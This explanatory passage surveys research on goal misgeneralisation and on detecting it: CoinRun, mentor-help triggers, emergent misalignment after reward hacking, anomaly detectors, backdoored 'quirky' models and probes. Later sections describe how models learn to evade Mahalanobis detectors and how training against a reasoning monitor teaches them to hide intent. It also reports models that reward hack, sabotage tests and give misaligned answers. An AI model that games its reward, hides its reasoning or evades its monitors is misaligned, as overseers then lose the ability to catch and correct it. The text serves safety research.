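Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

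Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it competently pursues something other than what the reward was for. In one example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to go right instead. The reward was correct throughout, but going to the coin and going right earned the same in every training level, so the training signal could not favour one over the other. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

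The refund agent could learn a similar rule. If every fraudulent claim among the 10,000 labels happened to lack an order number, the label model might learn to pay any claim that has one. A thief who buys stolen order numbers can then file claims that look ordinary.

The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A monitor that watched for a drop in expected reward as the agent passed the coin would have had almost nothing to detect. The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

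Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level were enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Both remedies require someone to suspect beforehand that the coin's position matters. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning in the new levels without any reward information.

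### Asking for help at the wrong moment

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent could notice the problem and ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin placed randomly. Whenever its score for the current step crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

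Five of the triggers used the agent's action probabilities. Two others used Deep SVDD, a detector trained to fit normal cases into the smallest possible sphere. It scores a new case by its distance from the centre. The table compares the triggers at equal rates of asking.

| Trigger | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action scores | How undecided the agent is about its next move | Better than no help, clearly worse than random requests |
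| Deep SVDD on screen images | How unlike the training screens the image is | Slightly better than the action scores |
| Deep SVDD on the agent's features | How unusual the agent's internal summary of the screen is | About as good as random requests |

Any help was better than none, but that says little for the triggers when asking at random did at least as well.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from scores on the training levels. A threshold that flagged 20% of steps there also flagged close to 20% in the new levels, and the same held at other settings. So overall, the agent was about as undecided in the new levels as in the old ones, even though it was failing at the task.

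With the action scores, most requests for help came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin and the level had not ended as usual. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin. Random requests probably did better because they brought in the expert earlier. Deep SVDD on the agent's features also produced requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between them and the appearance of the coin.

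Two request policies, trained directly on the new levels to see how much better a trigger could be, far outperformed every other method. An operator could not normally train on those levels. The policy given the screen requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's features requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, mainly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie.

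Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The critic's insensitivity to the coin supports this, but the evidence is indirect. A request policy may fail to use information that is available to it, and Langosco and colleagues found that both the coin and the wall influenced the critic at the end of a level. It seems safe to conclude only that features good enough for running to the right were a poor basis for detecting a misplaced coin. They probably could not provide the distance measure that Plaut's algorithm for asking a mentor needs.

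### Safety training that covers only some tasks

Language models can fail in a similar way when people judge their behaviour in one setting and developers use them in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training runs until it learned to reward hack. Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the task, for example by making a test program report success. The model then misbehaved in unrelated tests, which is called emergent misalignment.

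The researchers next applied ordinary safety training, based on human preferences and chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests, but misalignment persisted on agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. This suggests that the human preferences covered chats and that their effect did not fully carry over to other work. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the hacking or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

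In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced smaller versions of the same pattern. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. When the model was asked to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

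In one version of a second experiment, 20% of the training recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. No sensible input detector would flag a remark about a fishing trip, and a developer who tested only road trips would have found nothing wrong.

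Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute) trained four open-weight models on programming problems that allowed three kinds of cheating. The researchers told the models about the tricks either in the prompt or through about 70,000 invented documents. Most models learned to cheat, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. One of the worst, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of general questions and tried to frame a colleague in 65% of runs of another test. Even for this model, the comparison with one that had no chance to cheat was not clear-cut, because the comparison model had also drifted slightly. The researchers added no safety training afterwards, so they did not test the difference between chat and agentic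 tasks.

In 2026, another team used reinforcement learning alone, with no invented documents and a wider variety of loopholes. Its two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to cheat often on coding tasks, including some unlike those in training, but scored close to zero on tests of wider misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of it. The team suspects that its reinforcement learning taught a collection of tricks without changing the models' general character, but also considers that the training may have been too weak.

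Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reused some of those coding tasks to test whether good character would last through reinforcement learning. They first trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that forbids gaming an evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the model still learned to cheat on coding tasks. On short written tasks, which were very different, it cheated less than the original model did after the same reinforcement learning. Testing it only on written tasks would have understated its cheating.

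Some evidence points the other way. Plaut's *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization*, cited in *ClawSafety* (2026), found that agents kept their safety training through later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between chat and agentic settings. The later training was not designed to reward misbehaviour, which may partly explain the contrary result.

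None of these follow-ups tested a support detector. The nearest work, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), looks for signs of hacking inside the model as it writes, rather than checking whether a task resembles those that people judged. A detector that compared new tasks with the chat prompts from safety training would presumably flag nearly all agentic work, good or bad, while one that compared them with all the training data would flag hardly any.

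### Right answer, unusual reason

When an input looks ordinary, a monitor could still check whether the model handles it in the ordinary way. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, and ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, with a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is there. Now suppose a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames. The model predicts the swap, and so correctly predicts an unchanged picture. The prediction and the picture are both ordinary, but the reason for the prediction is unusual. The picture stays the same because somebody copied the diamond's appearance, whereas training pictures stay the same because light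 bounces off a stable object.

More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over trusted data. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the causes that explain the variation in the trusted data. An odd-looking input can pass this test if the model handles it normally, and an ordinary-looking one can fail.

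Christiano hoped that this would also catch a deceptive model, one that answers honestly in training because honesty serves its goals, then changes strategy after release. But the proposal needs a precise definition of an "explanation" of a model's behaviour, which ARC did not yet have. It also needs a way to find such explanations, which Christiano thought might well be impossible. Even then, the method may flag a case that nobody can judge.

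The test would miss some of this section's failures even if it worked perfectly, because they involve no unusual mechanism. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin for the same reason that it ran to the right in training. The label model pays the thief because there is an order number, which is the reason it has always paid.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Researchers can't easily obtain a model that deceives on its own initiative, so they build models with two known modes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses models that answer correctly when the prompt names a character like "Alice" and follow a faulty rule when it names one like "Bob". In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he gives 36 as the answer to 12 + 14.

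The detectors trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names they had not seen. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the best detector's AUROC for three of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
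| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The "best" columns also overstate what an operator could achieve, because without labelled anomalies they could not know which detector to choose. In one encouraging result, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's internal activations had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it was detecting more than wrong answers.

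EleutherAI had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of its test. That version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting the name alone. With varied names, the best average AUROC on Mistral was 0.87 for detectors that score each case as it arrives, and 0.94 for those that also use the unlabelled test cases as a batch.

A later update from EleutherAI covered Llama, on which every detector did poorly outside arithmetic. Llama followed Bob's rules less strongly than Mistral did, but it clearly followed them on several tasks. The distance between the model's average activations for Alice and Bob best predicted a detector's success, so overlapping features were again the obstacle. The group called the results "discouraging" and gave the work lower priority.

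### Attributing an output to trusted cases

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on activations. It makes many copies of the model, each with slightly altered weights. It then records each copy's loss on a set of trusted cases and on the new case, using the model's own answer as the label for the new case. If two cases depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

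Suppose four altered copies of the model have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted refund claim. If their losses on a new claim are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, so the model probably handles the two claims alike. If their losses on the new claim are instead 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the correlation is 0. The simplest version of the method averages the new claim's correlations with all trusted cases and raises an alarm if the average is low.

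The main tests used backdoors, hidden rules that make a model respond to a trigger in a set way. The table gives the AUROC on a language model with 2 billion parameters.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
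| A fixed tag, with training to hide it from a detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography is the most relevant case here because a user who writes software is not unusual. For images, the researchers scored each defence by combining the drop in successful attacks with the loss of accuracy, where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

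These results are much better than those on quirky models, but the two sets of tests are hard to compare. Keenan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky model, but only in arithmetic, where simpler detectors had already done very well, and without the step from easy to hard questions. A planted backdoor is also designed as a separate mechanism that has to leave normal performance intact, and their theory of why the method works depends on that. A bad habit that uses the same mechanism as good behaviour, such as running right, might correlate just as strongly with the trusted cases.

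The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per case on the small language model and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion parameters, while activation detectors take roughly a tenth of a second on the smaller model. At 26 seconds each, the refund desk's 1,000 daily claims would occupy a high-end graphics processor for more than seven hours. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to confirm its alarms, but theirs would then never check the cases the faster detector misses.

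Other monitors use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations for signs of deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROC scores above 0.99 for such probes on models with planted backdoors. It argues that a probe relies on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it writes. A model that treated the harmful answer as right would show no such conflict.

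### Training against the detector

A detector can stop working once developers train against its score. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 bad decisions in 1,000, and a detector flags 90 of them and none of the good ones. Of the 910 unflagged decisions, 10 are bad, or about 1%. The shop then penalises flagged decisions in training but keeps the customer ratings, which still reward careless payments. If the agent now makes 100 bad decisions in 1,000, all of the kind the detector misses, the detector flags nothing and 10% of unflagged decisions are bad.

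One backdoor was trained to look familiar to a Mahalanobis detector, using a penalty on high Mahalanobis scores for triggered inputs. The detector's AUROC was 0.66 on this backdoor, compared with 0.94 on a similar backdoor trained without the penalty. Attribution-based detection still worked perfectly, but the penalty did not target attribution, so the test does not show how well that method would work against a penalty that did.

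Written reasoning has the same weakness. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Khursheed and colleagues, found that reading a model's reasoning catches far more reward hacking than watching its actions alone, but that training against the monitor teaches the model to hide its intent. Training may also encourage misleading reasoning indirectly. In a few runs by Golechha and colleagues, models trained with a larger KL penalty more often reasoned about an honest solution and then cheated. They regard this result as tentative, but it would make sense, since the penalty favours reasoning that looks like the starting model's.

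Monitoring the outputs for drift does not solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy can adopt a shortcut such as flattery with little effect on its overall KL divergence. It describes methods that look for outliers in the model's internal features instead. Once those outlier scores become part of the training signal, the policy can learn to evade them too.

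An operator can keep a detector's score informative for longer by using its alarms only to choose which cases people examine, and by keeping a second detector out of training. But if the operator tries twenty training set-ups and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms from the second detector, it starts to favor agents whose failures that detector misses too.
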